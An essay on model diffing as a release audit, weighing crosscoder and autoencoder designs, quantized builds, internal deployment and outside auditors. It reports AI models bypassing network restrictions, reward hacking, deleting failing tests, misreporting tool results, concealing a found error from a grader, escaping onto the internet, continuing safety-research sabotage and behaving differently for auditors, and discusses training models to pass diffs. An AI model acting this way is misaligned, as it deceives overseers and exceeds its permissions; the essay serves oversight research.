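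Google DeepMind's interpretability team instead suggests using diffing agents both to compare release candidates or successive versions and to learn what a single dataset, reinforcement-learning environment or new training method did to a model. For future work, it mainly recommends optimising diffing methods for a specific real problem, such as finding and fixing a harmful behaviour in a real model. The team doesn't say that laboratories should skip diffing releases, but its list of uses suggests that a diff may be most useful well before release, when only one thing has changed and the people who changed it can still undo it.

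### The case for spending the time elsewhere

Nobody seems to have argued in print that diffing before release is a mistake. The case against it rests on results from other methods.

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from reinforcement learning. Another model summarised them and rated how concerning each one was, and researchers reviewed the results. They found that the model sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that let it shortcut its task. Attempts to do this appeared in about 0.05% of training episodes, so a sample of 300,000 would contain about 150. The reviewers could read what the model had done without first interpreting a latent.

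A similar review of Opus 4.6 found what Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". On one geometry problem, the model repeatedly calculated 24 and then wrote 48, because the answer key used for its reward wrongly listed 48. The researchers used interpretability methods to confirm that the model had memorised the wrong answer. A diff might have shown that a latent for frustration had risen, but somebody would still have had to find the faulty answer key.

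Reading transcripts has limits too. Anthropic saw loosely similar reward hacking while training Mythos Preview but couldn't tell how it would carry over to real use. A related idea is to have people evaluate randomly sampled conversations. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, as objecting that this doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems.

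Diffing also competes with other ways of examining a model's internals. For Opus 5, Anthropic gave a Claude-based investigator short text descriptions of the model's activations on transcripts that its monitoring had flagged. In one transcript, the model was auditing expenses and counted a receipt twice. It wrote in its visible reasoning that it would point out the overlap, but didn't do so in its report. The descriptions of its activations at that point included "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. This kind of check starts from suspicious-looking behaviour, so reviewers have fewer irrelevant latents to discard, but it can't find anything in transcripts that the monitoring didn't flag.

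### Three designs for a release

No laboratory has published a procedure for diffing every release, so the times below are rough and build on the earlier estimates.

#### A crosscoder every time

As soon as the final weights exist, the laboratory runs the old and new models over the same text and trains three Dedicated Feature Crosscoders on the activations. It pools the exclusive latents from all three into one list per model, then shortens both lists in the stages described earlier. One researcher reviews what remains of the new model's list, and another reviews the predecessor's.

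Training the three crosscoders on 16 billion tokens of text would take 1,000 GPUs about ten days. Each list of latents would then take about 91 hours to review, if screening leaves as many as it did for Qwen. The whole process would take nearly four weeks, about as long as Anthropic left between models in the first half of 2026.

If a laboratory diffs every release, nobody has to decide in advance which ones deserve scrutiny. But crosscoders work worst on small updates, where the list of latents exclusive to one model can be empty or full of false alarms. The laboratory would therefore often wait weeks for a list of little use.

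#### An inexpensive diff first

The laboratory feeds both models' activations to an existing autoencoder and checks that the autoencoder fits both models. One researcher reads the ten latents that rose most on each of eight sets of text, which takes about seven hours. Meanwhile, diffing agents question both models, because the agents may notice a new behaviour for which the existing autoencoder has no latent. If three changes look worrying, checking each in ordinary answers and writing it up takes another 12 hours, bringing the total to 19 hours.

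If the reader sees that a familiar latent has grown stronger, training a crosscoder adds little, and the next step should be steering and sampling. A crosscoder is more useful when the agents report a behaviour that no latent explains, or when the autoencoder fits the new model badly. A rule based only on the size of the changes would miss both cases. If the new model has a different architecture, the laboratory usually can't reuse the autoencoder and should go straight to a crosscoder.

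#### Diffs only after large changes

The post-training team lists what it changed since the last release, and someone outside the team decides whether the changes are large enough to require a crosscoder diff. Anthropic already uses a similar rule for other tests. According to the Opus 5 card, the company may skip laborious studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people carry out dangerous tasks, when a new model isn't more capable than earlier ones.

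Diffing only large updates uses crosscoders where they work best, since a larger update is more likely to produce genuine exclusive latents. The weakness of this design is the definition of "large". The GPT-4o update of April 2025 revised an existing product, so a rule based on computing power or capability would probably have exempted it. A rule that counted any new reward signal as a large change would have covered it. But the entry for reward signals was written in hindsight, and the next failure may come from a change that isn't on the list.

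#### Comparing the designs

The table assumes 12 releases a year, three of which need a crosscoder under the second and third designs.

| | Crosscoder every time | Inexpensive diff first | Large changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Two interpretability researchers | One researcher, and two if a crosscoder follows | Two researchers when a release qualifies |
| Time after training ends | Nearly four weeks | Two or three days, or about four weeks with a crosscoder | Nearly four weeks, or none |
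| What delays deployment | A confirmed harmful change, or an unfinished review | A confirmed harmful change, or an autoencoder that no longer fits | A confirmed harmful change in a release that qualified |
| Record | Every group of latents reviewed, with the decision | The top-ten lists, the fit checks and the reason for training a crosscoder or not | The list of training changes and the reason for each exemption |
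| Reviewers' hours per year | 12 × 182 = 2,184 | 12 × 19 + 3 × 182 = 774 | 3 × 182 = 546 |

A harmful change is "confirmed" when reviewers have found the behaviour in ordinary, unsteered answers and it is clearly more common than in the previous model. A latent that merely looks alarming shouldn't stop a release. Managers who release a model despite a confirmed harmful change should sign a written explanation.

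Diffing only after large changes saves 228 hours a year, about six weeks of one person's time, compared with running a quick diff first. That saving looks small given that nine releases would get no diff and the laboratory would have no baseline for ordinary updates. Anthropic says its alignment assessment of Mythos Preview drew on many hundreds of hours of expert time, so another 19 hours would add a few percent at most. Adding 182 hours would be harder to justify, because the same people could review many transcripts in that time.

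### Flaws that the predecessor already had

A diff finds what changed, so it misses any flaw that the old and new models share. Anthropic's post on the diff tool compares the auditor to an editor who trusts the previous edition of an encyclopedia and checks only the new entries, but earlier language models can't be trusted in this way. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw the model delete failing tests instead of fixing the fault, misreport the results of tools and invent missing data. Anthropic describes most of these behaviors as consistent with earlier models. If their rates hadn't changed, even a perfect diff against the predecessor would have missed them.

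An existing behavior can also become more dangerous without becoming more common. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was less prone than Opus 4.6 to unwanted actions but could do more damage when it took one, because it was more capable and people gave it more freedom. A reviewer who saw only that the latents for recklessness were less active would have wrongly concluded that the risk had fallen too.

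Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also miss slow drift. If a latent for flattery grows by 10% in every release, no single diff will reach a threshold of 1.5 times, but after 12 releases the latent will be 1.1¹² ≈ 3.1 times as strong. The laboratory can catch this by also comparing each new model with one fixed older model. If the same autoencoder still fits, this extra comparison only requires the averages saved from the earlier diff.

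The models that help with the audit may also have the flaw. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the automated evaluators in that card come largely from the Claude family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same objection applies when one Claude model labels another's latents.

### The build that users get

Developers often quantize a model before they serve it, meaning they store each weight with fewer bits. This saves memory and money but changes every weight slightly. Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that an evaluation is valid only for the build that was tested.

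Ferrara compressed several open models by different amounts and kept the prompts the same. The compressed models still refused harmful requests and still chose the unbiased answer on multiple-choice tests. But their answers to open questions contained stereotypes about a quarter of the time, in all eight languages tested. One question came from a landlord whose late-paying tenants included both students and middle-aged people.

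This is weaker evidence against compression than it sounds. The rate stayed between 24% and 27% across the levels of compression. Another language model did the scoring, and Ferrara concedes that whether more compression means more bias depends on which model scores the answers. The article gives no rate for the uncompressed models, which may well have volunteered stereotypes too. Ferrara's point about record-keeping doesn't depend on this evidence. In the cases he examined, the nominal precision label understated a build's compression by a factor of 3 to 14, so a record that gives only the label may describe a different model from the one users have.

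A laboratory can handle this with a second, low-compute diff between the full-precision model and the compressed one. The two have the same layers and split text into the same tokens, so they are about as easy to compare as two models can be. If the autoencoder fits the compressed model as well as the original and few latents change, the first diff probably still applies. The record should include the exact precision of both models.

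Other parts of the product can also change what users see. Anthropic's safety classifiers sometimes pass a request meant for Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8. With this rerouting on, the system scored slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on one measure of help with cyberattacks, although Anthropic judges the whole system safer. Comparing weights or activations would not reveal this difference, so at least some of the written answers in a diff should come from the product itself.

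### Internal use comes first

Laboratories use new models internally before they release them, and some of the damage happens then. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was told to keep its benchmark results private. It hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A diff scheduled for the week before public release would have come too late to prevent this. OpenAI took the model down, improved its safeguards and then put it back into internal use.

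Anthropic has tried an earlier check. It kept Mythos Preview out of its internal coding agents for 24 hours while staff from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments. In one, they replayed a week of real prompts from the company's coding agents. The staff combined their findings into a recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before allowing wider use. The assessments Anthropic names don't include a model diff.

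The check found no coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic went ahead. It later reported that the check had missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only once staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic attributed this to the difficulty of imitating very long sessions with the automated auditor, a test group too small to reproduce the variety of real use, and a short deadline that led people to concentrate on blatant failures. It still thinks the check was worthwhile and plans to repeat it, with a rehearsal on an earlier snapshot.

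A diff that needs about 13 GPU-hours and a day of reading would fit into such a window, but a full crosscoder wouldn't. The smaller diff would still share one of the window's main weaknesses, because it also depends on the text the models read. The replayed coding prompts would be a good start, although they come from sessions with an older model and don't include whatever the new model does on its own three hours into a task.

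Timing is another difficulty, because training continues after internal use begins. Anthropic took the activations for its Opus 5 analysis from an earlier snapshot than the one it released. So a laboratory that diffs a model before internal use should diff again when the final weights exist. The second diff can compare the earlier snapshot with the final one, as the two are closely related and easy to compare.

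The law gives laboratories little reason to choose one time for an audit over another. Of three state laws on frontier AI, only California's SB 53 was in effect when Transformer's article appeared. It requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and to review their safeguards before they deploy a model or use it extensively themselves, but it sets no minimum standard for either requirement.

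### Training until the diff looks clean

If a laboratory trains a model to produce a clean diff, a clean diff stops being good evidence. The crudest way to do this is to penalise a suspicious latent during training. The model may then lose the behaviour associated with that latent, or it may keep the behaviour but represent it in a way the dictionary doesn't capture.

Anthropic follows a comparable rule for a model's written reasoning. It says in the Opus 4.5 card that it still does not train on the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. The usual argument is that a model trained to write innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing. Nobody seems to have published a similar commitment about diffs.

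In its post, the Google DeepMind team proposes using diffing tools to guide the optimisation of a test model that has secret knowledge but otherwise behaves as much like the original model as possible. This is a sensible way to make a harder test for auditors, but a laboratory that optimised a release candidate the same way would end up with a model whose flaws its own diff was bad at finding.

Repeated attempts cause a milder version of the problem, even if nobody trains on the diff. Take a diff that catches a harmful change 72% of the time, as in the earlier example of two successive tests. Suppose the team's fix never removes the behaviour, and the team retrains and diffs the model up to five times. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one clean result is

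1 − 0.72⁵ ≈ 81%

The team should record every attempt, including failures, and judge the fix by how often the behaviour appears in ordinary answers. It should also hold back some texts until the last diff. Correcting the cause, such as a badly designed reward, is much safer than training against the latent that exposed it.

### Could outside auditors run the diff?

An outsider who can send prompts to both models can already run Google DeepMind's diffing agents. Fifty runs of ten turns, with five answers from each model per turn, require at most 5,000 answers in total. The developer has to keep the old model available with the same settings as the new one, preferably without its external safety filters.

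The UK AI Security Institute has had roughly this kind of access. It tested a snapshot of Opus 5 before release, with access to the model's full reasoning and without external safety classifiers, and compared the results with those of four earlier models. In one test, the model had to continue a session in which it had already begun to sabotage safety research. Opus 5 carried on with the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples (0.1%), compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5. This was a fixed evaluation, but the same access would support an open search for differences.

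To compare latents, the auditor needs the models' activations, but not necessarily their weights. The laboratory could run both models on the auditor's texts and hand over the average strength of every latent. The auditor would have to trust the laboratory's autoencoder and its labels, but could keep the texts secret until the final weights exist, which would make it hard to train the model to pass. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, would let the auditor confirm that the model tested was the one released. To train an independent crosscoder, the auditor would need to run both models on billions of tokens, almost certainly inside the laboratory's systems.

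Anthropic may soon allow something like this. On 12 September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier laboratories. According to Krywko, evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish their findings. The company could remove proprietary or security-sensitive details, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. This distinction would be hard to apply to diffs, because a list of what changed between two models also roughly shows how the company trained the new one.

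Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents are as useless as none. This seems especially true of diffing, because an auditor who sees that a latent for blunt speech has become more active has to ask the post-training team whether anyone intended it. Chiodo also thinks that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, but few people outside the laboratories have trained a dictionary on a frontier model. He and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards worry that auditors who work alongside a company's staff will become reluctant to criticise them.

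Models may also behave differently for auditors. In August 2026, Transluce reported that frontier models adapted their answers to the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but answers to AI laboratory employees tended to be more cautious. If only the new model does this, an auditor who identifies herself will see a safer model than the public gets, and the diff will show an improvement. She should also run some of the prompts as an ordinary user and compare the results.

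From January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require third-party audits of whether companies follow their safety plans, but not of whether the plans are adequate. If a laboratory included a diff in its plan, an auditor would have to check that the laboratory had run it, which could discourage laboratories from including one.
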